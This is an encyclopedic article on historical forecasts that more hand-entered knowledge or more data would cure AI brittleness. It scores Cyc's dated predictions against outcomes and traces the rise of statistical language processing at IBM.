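# Forecasts that more knowledge or more data would end AI brittleness, and how they fared

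## What is brittleness, and how can a forecast of its end be scored?

In artificial intelligence (AI), brittleness is the tendency of a system to fail badly, often with no sign that anything is wrong, on cases its builders did not foresee. Since the 1960s, AI researchers have predicted its end, usually arguing that systems fail in surprising ways because they don't know enough, and will stop once they hold enough knowledge or have learned from enough data. Some forecasters gave dates, quantities and tests, and many of those dates have passed.

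### Expert systems and common sense

Brittleness became a familiar complaint with expert systems, the programs that dominated AI in the 1980s. They were meant to reproduce the skill of a human specialist in a narrow field. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote what they learned as rules, each with a pattern and an action. When the facts of a case matched a rule's pattern, the program carried out the action, which often added a new fact for other rules to match.

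John McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. His main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But McCarthy reported that if a user typed in that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die from loss of fluids long before that, and MYCIN's rules did not cover death. When a user entered a bacterium identified only after MYCIN was completed, the program replied "unrecognized response". This failure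 was milder because the physician could see it, whereas the cholera advice looked just like good advice.

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987) described expert systems as working on a high plateau of competence and then dropping off its edge. They imagined a skin-disease program that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. Every rule in such a program could be correct and the answer still absurd, because the program lacked the fact that cars do not catch diseases. People also reach the limits of their expertise, but their performance declines more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on a comparison with leaking water pipes, and finally on hitting it.

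The skin program lacks common sense knowledge, which nearly everyone has and nobody writes down. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the paper that set out a project to enter such knowledge by hand, opens with McCarthy's description of brittleness. It defines common sense as the knowledge an encyclopedia would assume its readers already had, for instance that an object cannot be in two places at once. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the same lecture on expert systems, McCarthy gives the example of a glass of water spilled from the podium. Everyone in the room knows, without solving the equations of fluid flow, that the glass will break almost at once and that people sitting ten feet away will stay dry.

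### Jaggedness

"Jaggedness," a newer word, means uneven ability, where a system does well on hard tasks and fails on others that look easier or nearly the same. It is easily mistaken for a synonym of brittleness. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and describes models that answer one prompt very well, then give a wrong answer with full confidence when a user changes a few words. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) similarly defines it as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs.

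Brittleness is failure on cases the builders did not foresee, while jaggedness is unevenness across abilities, whether or not anyone foresaw it. If a company releases a model with a warning that it misreads clock faces, the model is jagged, but its failures on clocks don't count as brittleness because the company expected them. A program that is equally mediocre at every task is not jagged, but it may still fail badly on a new kind of input.

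A system's performance can also become more uneven as it improves. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 variants of language models for as many distinct ideas as they could produce on each of 155 open scientific questions. The weak models produced few ideas on every question, while the strongest produced very few on some and very many on others.

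The two properties are linked in practice because people judge an unfamiliar system by what they know of other people. A person who can prove a theorem can presumably count the chairs in a room, so they expect the same of an AI system. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, including common sense reasoning, and that people therefore badly misjudge how a model's skill at one task will carry over to others. If so, a model with a jagged profile will keep producing results that its builders and users did not expect.

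### Why more knowledge was supposed to help

The usual argument that brittleness can be cured has three premises: a program fails on the unexpected because it lacks some piece of knowledge, people can supply what is missing, and the failures will stop once people have supplied enough.

The best supported of these claims was that missing knowledge causes failures. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed to Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one chemical formula, geometry alone allowed about 43 million candidate structures. Adding several sources of chemical knowledge cut the number to about 1.1 million, and rules for interpreting one further kind of measurement left a single candidate. This is good evidence that knowledge improves performance inside a field, but much weaker evidence about what happens outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum called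 their claim about unexpected situations the Breadth *Hypothesis* because they had less hard evidence for it.

Whether people can supply the missing knowledge depends partly on how much there is. Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that a writer can assume a reader shares many hundreds of thousands of facts, perhaps a few million. That is a lot to type in, but a team could finish it. Lenat and colleagues also expected the work to speed up as people added to the knowledge base (the store of facts and rules from which a program draws conclusions), because someone entering a new item could find a similar one, copy it and edit the differences.

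McCarthy was less sure that the knowledge would fit into an expert system's rules. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain a noise or a silence, whereas a rule in an expert system ties the fact to one procedure. Human experts also often could not put into words the knowledge behind their judgements, a difficulty that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes under its old name, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

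The forecast depends most on the claim that enough knowledge would end surprising failures, and critics have challenged that claim hardest. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) agree that expert systems failed on unusual cases partly because they lacked obvious facts, but deny that any number of such facts adds up to common sense. They say a system must also recognise that something odd is going on, apply the relevant fact in time, and drop a line of thought that is getting nowhere. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already answered this objection. They argued that methods for choosing and applying knowledge are themselves knowledge, so builders can enter those too, and a simple general mechanism will run them.

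This answer is clever but perhaps too flexible. If know-how about using facts also counts as knowledge, then every failure is a case of missing knowledge, and a new failure shows only that the system does not have enough yet. The argument becomes testable when someone states beforehand how much knowledge is enough, or by what date the failures will stop.

The proposed remedy for brittleness changed over the decades, while the argument for it stayed much the same. In the 1980s people entered facts and rules by hand. Most explicit human knowledge is in written text, so collections of text offered an alternative to manual entry. In the 1990s and 2000s machine learning, in which algorithms build predictive models from data, rose to prominence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) dates the next change to around 2010, when huge datasets from the Web and fast parallel chips made deep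 neural networks practical. These models have many layers of simple connected units and are loosely inspired by the brain. The remedy then became scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computation. Mitchell, like Brachman and Levesque, found that the new systems were still brittle. Whether more layers and more data would fix this was still an open debate in 2021, according to Mitchell.

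### Taking a forecast apart

A forecast that brittleness will end usually combines three claims, some of which may prove true while others prove false. The input target is how much knowledge or data people will gather, and by when. The named failures are the specific mistakes the system will stop making or the tests it will pass. The claim of general robustness is that new, unforeseen failures will become rare.

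The input target needs a separate score because meeting it doesn't show that the rest of the forecast was right. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, makes the general point that data and computation are inputs to a system and do not by themselves describe its capability. Costa set out to build a dated forecast from public records of 62 AI systems, but only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a score for the length of tasks they could complete, the chosen measure of ability.

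Fixes for named failures should be judged separately from general robustness, because builders can repair almost any mistake they know about by adding a rule or a batch of examples. Evidence for general robustness has to come from cases nobody prepared the system for.

Each part then gets one of five marks: met, met late, missed, not yet due, or too vague to score. Suppose the director of a laboratory wrote this in 1990: "By 1996 our medical program will hold a million facts. It will no longer find diseases in cars, and it will be as reliable as a family doctor on cases we never thought of." The staff enter the millionth fact in 1999. In 1996 the program no longer finds diseases in cars. That same year, outsiders test it on 100 unusual cases they devised, and it gives absurd answers to 31 of them, compared with two for family doctors.

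| Part of the forecast | What the director promised for 1996 | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input target | A million facts | The total reached a million in 1999 | Met late |
| Named failure | No diseases found in cars | The program turned cars away in 1996 | Met |
| General robustness | As reliable as a family doctor on unforeseen cases | 31 absurd answers in 100, against 2 for doctors | Missed |

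If the director had promised only that the program would be "far more sensible", the last part would be too vague to score, and with a date of 2040 it would still be too early to score the forecast.

The same rule applies to sceptics. A critic's 1990 forecast that no quantity of facts would ever stop the program diagnosing cars missed in 1996. A "never" that events have not contradicted stays "not yet due" indefinitely, because it has no date by which it could be confirmed. This is a little hard on sceptics, who may be right for decades without scoring a "met", but otherwise anyone could score one by leaving out the deadline.

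The marks also depend on how one reads the forecast. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend judging a forecast by its original words, not the author's later explanations, and looking for the most reasonable version that events could prove wrong. They tried this on the forecasts for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999, which they split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, rating them true or weakly true in 42% of cases and false or weakly false in 46%. They could not classify the remaining 11% or so. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 out of 108 correct in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues had been fairly generous themselves, accepting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Some of those statements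 would be "met late" under the five marks.

### Hazards of collecting old forecasts

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that most arguments on the subject rely on a few examples, either spectacular misses to show that such forecasting is hopeless or hits to show the opposite. In the history of AI, the misses make better stories, and some have been exaggerated in the retelling. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Mitchell includes the line in a list of overconfident predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original and found that Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face work. Simon's prediction for 1980 was still wrong, but his full forecast was more modest than the quotation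 suggests. A 1970 *Life* article reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

Systematic searches are skewed too. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection of 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

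Forecasts that were too cautious are easier to forget. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and practised forecasters predicted scores on benchmarks, including a mathematics test called MATH. Both groups guessed too low, and the actual results were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. Numerical forecasts can also be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes predictions of nearly 90% on a software test where the actual scores were lower. Neither miss is very memorable, so a count of forecasts met and missed is a poor measure of how well AI researchers predict in general. It is more useful for seeing which part of a forecast was wrong.

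The other hazard is that many famous remarks express an attitude but make no claim that can be checked. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, "either now or in the near future". He gave no date, but even a dated forecast can be too vague to score. Open Philanthropy contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Anyone can check the carbon dioxide figure, but scoring the weather prediction requires deciding how accurate "reliable" means. When McCarthy was asked in 1977 how long AI's remaining work would take, he said five to 500 years, an honest answer that may not be possible to score until 2477. Remarks like these can be recorded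 as evidence of what people expected, but they are scored only if every reasonable reading gives the same result.

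## What did Cyc's builders predict, and what happened by their deadline?

Marvin Minsky made one of the earliest estimates of how much a sensible machine would have to know. In his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing*, a 1968 collection of AI research, he wrote that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and about a million for great intelligence. He told readers who found these figures too low to multiply them by ten. He gave no date, so his estimate can't be scored as a forecast. Minsky returned to the argument in *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, a section of his later book *The Emotion Machine*. He reasoned that a person might know a million things in each important realm of life, and that it is easy to think of a dozen such realms but hard to think of a hundred, so a machine might need a few dozen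 million items.

Cyc was an attempt to type that knowledge in. Douglas Lenat started the project in September 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Over the next six years, he and his colleagues published forecasts with dates and quantities. In their first paper, they also stated what they would do if they failed.

### How Cyc would cope with the unexpected

Lenat's earlier programs had learned for a while and then stopped. AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared the two programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They thought the learning methods were probably adequate and that the programs had started with too little knowledge. A learner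 picks up new things at the edge of what it already knows, so the more a program knows, the faster it should learn.

AM and Eurisko showed that learning from a small knowledge base eventually stalled. Nobody had a program with a large one, so the claim that learning would then accelerate was an extrapolation.

If the diagnosis was right, people would at first have to enter a broad stock of common knowledge by hand. When a specialised rule failed, Cyc would fall back on more general knowledge from that stock or search it for an analogy in a distant field.

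Lenat and colleagues illustrated falling back with a medical rule. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has x. A conventional expert system would apply this seemingly harmless rule even though it contains no knowledge of what asking a question involves. Each time the rule led to a wrong diagnosis, someone would have to trace the error and add an exception, for instance that people may lie about insanity in the family.

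Cyc would first have the expert explain the terms. The expert would classify this kind of asking as querying, which the knowledge base already described as a form of two-way communication. The general conditions for communication were that the listener must understand the message and the speaker must want to convey it. The condition for remembering was that the memory is accurate. Cyc could negate these conditions to produce six ways for the rule to fail. The patient might have misunderstood the question, lied, or misremembered. The doctor might have misunderstood the reply, misremembered its significance, or not really wanted to ask.

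The person who wrote the rule need not have thought of any of this. A few facts about communication could protect every rule in which one person asks another something, so the example is a proposal for reducing brittleness and not just a call for more facts. But the team admitted that the list has no natural end. The patient might be deaf, or a noise might drown out the answer, and someone could always go into more detail. The program also can't determine from such a list which problem has occurred with the patient in the room.

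Lenat and colleagues' main example of analogy was medicine as warfare. Bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers, drugs to weapons, and containing an infection to containing an invasion. If Cyc had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it would suggest creating one and make most of the substitutions itself. The knowledge base had to be broad because useful analogies can come from any subject, but useless ones can too. As an example of an analogy with little use, they noted that juries have twelve members and shops sell doughnuts by the twelve. They expected to need special rules for finding analogies, extending them and limiting those that went too far.

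The team worked from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, mostly to identify the knowledge it left out. They began with a short article on coke, a fuel made by heating coal without air and used to extract metal from ore. To understand the article, a reader has to know that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that people would use the process only if the metal were worth more than the coal and ore. Lenat and colleagues wrote down such facts, attached each one to the most general concept for which it held, and then asked what someone would need to know to understand those facts. They had considered loading the encyclopedia's text directly, but AI programs of the time could extract practically nothing from it.

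### The forecasts, from 1985 to 1990

Under the 1985 plan, the researchers would first encode about 400 articles, one of each distinct type. Then, between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the remaining 99 percent, about 30,000 articles, by copying and editing existing entries. For example, they could turn the entry for pewter into one for Britannia metal. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the team assumed that each person could encode one paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, the work would take about 150 person-years.

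Lenat and colleagues said in advance what missing each milestone would mean. If the 400 types were not within reach after a few years, it would be time "to rethink the entire project". If the larger group of workers could not enter knowledge consistently, and no remedy helped, the failure could be fatal. If the encyclopedia was nowhere near complete after roughly a decade, the project would need serious replanning.

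In the autumn of 1985, each new article required dozens of new common sense entries. Cyc's builders guessed that after the first few thousand articles the figure would settle at about 0.1, or one new entry for every ten articles. The whole approach depended on this drop, because at a high rate the background knowledge would keep growing for as long as people kept adding articles. If people share a limited stock of background knowledge, an article on panthers should need almost nothing beyond what an article on lions had already required.

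The milestone most closely related to brittleness was a weaker test. The team would connect Cyc to expert systems and other programs and measure how much their performance improved. If it did not improve, one possible explanation was that Cyc had not yet passed the "knee of the curve", the point where the benefits begin. Without a stated position for the knee, the team could treat a disappointing result as a reason to add more knowledge.

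In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a curve of a program's performance on a task against the amount of knowledge it has, with three thresholds. Below the first, the program has too little knowledge even to state the problem. Between the first and the second, which they called the competence threshold, each added piece of knowledge improves performance more than the one before, until the program performs like a typical practitioner. After that, the curve flattens. Extra knowledge is still useful but mostly covers rare cases, and at the third threshold, the total expert threshold, the program handles nearly all of those too.

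Lenat and Feigenbaum gave numbers only for narrow tasks. In many useful applications, 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence, and about as many again took the program much of the way to total expertise. They had no measurements for common sense, unlike the researchers who later plotted the accuracy of language programs against the amount of text. The curve of competence against knowledge was also less encouraging than it looks, because many unforeseen cases are rare and lie on the flat part, where each additional fact helps least. Unless general knowledge and analogy could cover many rare cases at once, Cyc would reach ordinary competence quickly but keep failing on those cases.

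A companion drawing shows where the famous date came from. It plots the speed of acquiring knowledge against the amount already known, with separate curves for hand entry, learning through language, and discovery. The hand-entry curve stays roughly level. As the knowledge base grows, related concepts take longer to find, but there is more to copy from, and the two effects might cancel out. The language curve starts near zero and rises as the program understands more. It passes the hand-entry curve at the crossover, after which the program acquires knowledge faster by reading than people can enter it by hand.

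If people enter h items a year, and the program can add items faster by reading than people can by hand once it holds K items, the crossover comes after about K/h years. The team could measure h from their own work, but they had to guess K.

Lenat and Feigenbaum based their guess on the total number of concepts a person knows, which they put at about a million. Three estimates agreed with that figure. Thirty thousand encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, where a frame is the record that describes one concept, gives 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Minsky assumed four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which over 200,000 hours gives 800,000. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because 30 frames per article and four memories per hour were also guesses, and 200,000 hours is longer than the time from birth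 to 21, even including sleep. Lenat and Feigenbaum also mentioned much larger counts based on brain cells and on mental images, but set them aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories.

Cyc's builders thought it would need 20 to 50 percent of the full million, because a program that failed to recognise several concepts in a row would be too hard to talk to. They predicted that a system with under a million frames would bring "a significant performance increase" and would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and one decade. The system would then learn by reading for perhaps another decade, until it had human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. In a third stage, it would do research of its own.

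Cyc's builders were fairly careful to say how confident they were. They claimed overwhelming evidence that specialised knowledge makes programs competent, a moderate basis for their three-stage programme, and only "suggestive evidence" that anyone could carry it out before 2000. Their dates were inconsistent, since the same paper describes the programme as work for the coming three decades, which would end well into the twenty-first century.

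The most exact forecast came two years later, in Lenat's *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989). He reported that Cyc had about half a million entries and expected about five million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he wrote, it would become cost-effective for Cyc to grow by learning "mostly on its own and from online texts". He answered the title's question with a tongue-in-cheek date, "September 1, 1994", ten years after the project began. He was serious about the ten-year timescale, though, because he also wrote that the crossover to learning was still on schedule. He expected Cyc to set off a great revival of machine learning, and his colleagues to count him as a learning researcher again in the second half of the 1990s.

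Lenat also reported progress on the critical number, saying that each new fact was taking less work to enter because the basic concepts had begun to converge. He gave no rate per article, which rules out a comparison with the 1985 figure of 0.1.

In a 1990 midterm report, Lenat and R. V. Guha, one of the project's leading members, still expected the crossover in the mid-1990s. People had been putting each piece of knowledge into Cyc by hand, like brain surgeons. After the crossover, they would be more like tutors, helping the program as it read for itself.

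### What existed in 1994 and 1995

The deadline passed while the team was still adding knowledge by hand. The amount of knowledge Cyc was thought to need, K in the arithmetic above, had grown faster than Cyc itself. Lenat gave WIRED an interview in April 1994, five months before the joke date. According to WIRED's *CYC-O*, his estimate of the rules needed had risen from one million to two million and then to four million, and another 20 to 40 million things remained to be added over the next decade.

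A year after the deadline, Lenat (1995) reported in *A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and about a million hand-written axioms, general statements such as "You have to be awake to eat." Cyc had inferred and stored millions more.

Comparing this with the 1989 forecast of 50 million requires care because the units changed. In 1989 Lenat counted entries in a knowledge base made of frames, each with slots for facts about its concept. By 1995 the team had moved to a form of logic in which one general statement can replace many slots. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list post from June 2001, reports that the team had also cut the database to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies shortly before an outside visit in 1994. It puts the 2001 total at 1.4 million assertions, three times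 the number at the time of the visit. On those figures, Cyc held a little under half a million assertions in 1994 and a little under two million before the cut, still far below the forecast. Counting the millions of stored inferences brings the total closer, but "millions" suggests fewer than 50 million.

Lenat argued in 1995 that the exact number of assertions in Cyc was misleading. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. One assertion that different professions rarely overlap, plus a thousand ordinary assertions, could replace a million rules of the form "Surgeons are rarely masons". This is a fair reason not to judge a knowledge base by its size, and the pruning probably made Cyc better. It is also a reason not to base forecasts on size, yet Lenat had tied the crossover to two tenfold increases in size.

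The rate of work suggests that the predicted increases were never likely. A million axioms in a person-century is 10,000 per person-year. In 1989 Lenat needed 4.5 million more entries by mid-1990, at most eighteen months away. At that rate, this would have taken about 300 people working for the whole period. An entry in the old format was probably smaller than an axiom, so fewer people might have been enough, but the project had only dozens entering knowledge.

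The forecasts of labour look better. Lenat and Feigenbaum had budgeted two person-centuries for the decade, and Lenat reported one. A defender of the project could say that it never had the staff the plan required, and that twice the people might have produced twice the axioms by 1995. Two million axioms would still have been far from 50 million, and below the four million rules that Lenat had in mind by 1994.

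Whether Cyc reached the predicted crossover is easier to judge than whether it reached the predicted size, because size depends on how one counts. In 1995 Lenat wrote that the project was still "moving toward the transition point" at which Cyc would support learning and language understanding. If reading had become the more efficient way to add knowledge soon afterwards, the knowledge base should have grown very quickly, but it went only from about a million axioms in 1995 to 1.4 million assertions in 2001.

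Lenat also described the start of the project differently in 1995. He wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". In 1985 the team had admitted that it might fail in some ways, but had also written that AI researchers already understood enough to do the job and that nobody had sat down and done it. Under the rule that Armstrong and colleagues proposed, the 1985 forecast has to stand as originally written.

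### Was Cyc less brittle?

Cyc could miss an input target and still improve, so how it behaved matters more. Lenat's 1995 article describes two prototypes in operation. One helped users build a table by working out what they meant by each column and searching several databases for the contents. The other looked for nonsense in existing data, such as employees who had apparently been hired before they were born or had listed themselves as their emergency contacts.

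The second prototype addressed the failure that Lenat and Feigenbaum had mocked with their example of a car with measles. A conventional database will accept a hiring date earlier than a birth date unless someone has explicitly forbidden it, but Cyc could catch the error from general knowledge about people. The prototype is limited evidence about brittleness because the builders chose the examples. Most of the other applications in the article were only plans, such as a word processor that would catch the error if a writer had "Huck" resting his toes on a warm wooden "sock" instead of a dock. Analogy, which had been half the remedy in 1985, does not appear among the article's lessons or applications.

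Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had tried Cyc the year before, in 1994. Stanford Magazine calls him one of the few independent experts to have questioned it, and reports that after a short session he found neither its reasoning nor its knowledge as good as advertised. According to the 2001 mailing-list post, Pratt brought a list of prepared questions, but the session barely got into them. The post's writer guessed that Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic reports had led Pratt to expect, and doubted that its growth since then would have made a qualitative difference.

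One visitor's short session can't establish how often a system fails, and that guess about coverage is second-hand. But Pratt came in the year when Cyc was supposed to become ready to read, and he asked questions that its builders had not chosen. The team's own demonstrations could not test how Cyc handled such questions. If the knowledge base had held most of what everyone knows, Cyc should have handled everyday questions easily.

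### Later dates and the final count

In 1995, Lenat gave no new exact date for the crossover. He wrote that his hopes for machine learning and language understanding "in the next 10 years are very high", and that in a decade Cyc could help a word processor notice when an author had promised to discuss something later and never did. These predictions are less definite than the 1989 forecast, and "could help" and "very high" make them harder to check. But he did move the expected benefits from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, by which time the project would be twenty years old.

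The next announcement that Cyc was ready came much later. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a new company, Lucid, that was selling applications of Cyc. Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, on a program to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor would be able to type a request in ordinary English and see the reasoning behind each match. The partners had to add new information to the knowledge base and build a new interface for the doctors' questions. People built expert systems the same way in the 1980s, one field at a time, though such work is normal for commercial software and the program may have served the clinic well.

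In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp describes 35 years of work and credits a large team with "painstakingly identifying and formally axiomatizing" tens of millions of rules. The company advertises this effort as a strength, and it may be one for some customers, because people can inspect handwritten rules. But Cycorp doesn't say that Cyc had been learning mostly by itself since the 1990s, which it would surely have mentioned if it were true.

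In 1989 Lenat had expected Cyc's knowledge to make reading possible, but large language models later learned to read from enormous amounts of text without a hand-built knowledge base. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which appeared shortly before Lenat's death, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining these models with Cyc. Cyc could check a model's output and supply true statements for its training, while the model could suggest new assertions for Cyc.

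Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an outsider's essay based on extensive archival research, puts the project's final totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu, a severe critic, concludes that the project failed and that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Liu also complains that Cycorp was secretive and insular, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the system could do. The totals work out to 15,000 assertions per person-year, compared with 10,000 in the first decade. The comparison is rough because some of the later labour went into applications, but a program that had begun to read for itself should have raised output per person by far more than half.

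| Forecast | Due | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole desk encyclopedia, 30,000 articles (1985) | About 1995 | About 100,000 concepts in 1995, where the encyclopedia would have needed some 900,000 frames | Missed |
| A "significant performance increase" from under a million frames (1987) | Mid-1990s | Some working prototypes, but no agreed measure of performance | Too vague to score |
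| Human-level breadth and depth of knowledge (1987) | About 2004 to 2007 | No such system | Missed |
| Five million entries (1989) | Mid-1990 | About a million axioms in 1995, and about 30 million assertions in the end | Met late |
| Fifty million entries (1989) | End of 1994 | About 30 million assertions in the end | Missed |
| Crossover to learning mostly from text (1989) | End of 1994 | People were still writing the rules decades later | Missed |
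| A revival of machine learning, set off by Cyc (1989) | Late 1990s | The revival came, from statistical methods that did not use Cyc | Missed |

The "met late" rating assumes that an assertion counts for at least as much as an entry. The figure of 0.1 new entries per article has no row in the table because the team published no later figure for it. The forecast of human-level knowledge included the word "may", so some readers might consider it too vague to rate. These caveats don't affect the crossover forecast, which Lenat described clearly and gave a date for several times.

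### Too little knowledge, or the wrong theory?

Before the deadline, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had argued that Cyc had a more basic problem than its schedule. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a long reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, he objected that they went straight from a broad conviction that intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge to engineering details such as frames and slots. They had skipped the theory needed to connect the two, an account of what it is for a system to represent or understand anything. Smith doubted that knowledge can be stored in a fully explicit form, ready for any use, because what a sentence means depends on who is using it, where and for what purpose. People also reason about a world they take part in, whereas Cyc had only descriptions of it.

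Lenat and Feigenbaum regarded such worries as engineering problems. Their 1987 paper had already listed perception, movement and anything that people did not yet know how to represent as possible limits "in principle". They proposed to describe perception and movement in enough detail for Cyc to understand people who see and move, and to use real examples to determine how much detail was enough. They distrusted arguments about what could not work and thought the way to find out was to build Cyc.

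Building Cyc taught the team that some assertions are true only in certain contexts. At first they put all assertions into one common pool and tried to make each true regardless of circumstances. Lenat's 1995 article explains that they changed this because a statement like "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false during heart surgery and in total darkness. The team therefore labelled every assertion with the contexts in which it held and wrote rules for carrying a fact from one context to another. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of specialised contexts, such as weddings, camping trips and business meetings.

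This partly addressed Smith's point that meaning depends on circumstances, while keeping the original bet, because people could write contexts down too. It is unclear how much of his objection remains. A program with one context for surgery and another for camping still has to recognise which one it is in, and unexpected cases often fit neither.

Another, less philosophical explanation is that Cyc could hold the right facts and still fail to use them. Lenat and Feigenbaum welcomed the fact that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs, but a program answering a question has to search or ignore those trillion possibilities. In 1987 they proposed putting off the problem of finding the relevant entries until the knowledge base was very large. By 1995 the team had given up completeness of inference to gain speed and expressiveness, so Cyc might fail to find an answer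 that followed from its entries. Brachman and Levesque later objected that common sense includes bringing the right fact to mind in time, which fits this difficulty well.

The remaining defence, which the team prepared in 1985, is that the knowledge base had not yet reached the knee of the curve. This was still reasonable in 1995, because Cyc had far less knowledge than Lenat then thought it needed, but it became much harder to maintain as Cyc grew. In a 1994 interview, Lenat put the missing knowledge at 20 to 40 million items. Cyc eventually held about 30 million, and people were still writing them.

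## What did champions of statistical language processing expect from more text?

While Cyc's staff were typing in facts so that a program could one day read, other researchers were building useful programs that processed text without understanding it. These programs counted how often words occurred together and how often human translators had chosen particular translations for them. Researchers didn't have to enter the knowledge by hand, because existing texts and translations already contained evidence of it. If a program failed on an unfamiliar phrase, the remedy was to find more text.

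### Counting instead of writing rules

The method came from speech recognition. Church and Mercer (1993), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, describe a recogniser that IBM brought to its Yorktown Heights laboratory in 1972. Its builders had set its scores by hand, and it got 35% of the test sentences right. The Yorktown group replaced those scores with probabilities estimated from recordings, and accuracy rose to more than 80%.

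The group then removed expert knowledge by deleting the pronouncing dictionary. They had the program assume that people say every word as it is spelled, so that "through" began with something like "tuh huh ruh". The program learned from the recordings that g and h are often silent. It still got 43% of the sentences right, more than the version the experts had tuned. But the gains from data levelled off early in these experiments, with 85 sentences in 100 correct after 600 training examples and 83 after 1,070. The results were strong evidence that learned numbers work better than experts' guesses, but the evidence that more data would always help was much weaker.

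In the late 1980s, Robert Mercer, Peter Brown and their IBM colleagues applied the same idea to translation. They treated a French sentence F as an English sentence that had been garbled on the way, and looked for the English sentence E that maximised

Pr(E) × Pr(F | E).

The second factor, the translation model, is the probability that a translator would turn E into F. The group estimated it from parallel text (documents paired with their translations), using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The first factor, the language model, is the probability that anyone would write E at all, and it can be estimated from English text alone. The language model was usually an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it. Church and Mercer give the example of a scanner that can't tell "form" from "farm" in the phrase "pure form of". An n-gram model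 can choose between them using word counts, without any information about what farms are.

A program that relies on counts has none for what it has never seen, so its success on new sentences depends on coverage, or how densely its training examples fill the range of sentences it will be given. John Cocke, a computer scientist at IBM, had a quick test for coverage, which Mercer recalled in a talk transcribed as Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Twenty Years of Bitext*. Cocke asked whether a collection contained "hacksaw", "pickle" and a third word that Mercer had forgotten. The only one of the group's English collections to pass was about 100 million words of legal depositions from an antitrust case against IBM.

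The slogan of this movement was "There is no data like more data". Fred Jelinek, who led the IBM group, wrote that Mercer had said it at a workshop in 1985, but Jelinek's printed account came about twenty years later. The firmest early record is the 1993 article, in which Church and Mercer twice put a close variant, "more data are better data", in quotation marks. They were making the modest point that rare words like "imaginable" turn up in large collections and not in small ones. The familiar wording had appeared in print by 2006, in Franz and Brants's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Google's announcement that it was releasing word counts from a trillion words of web text.

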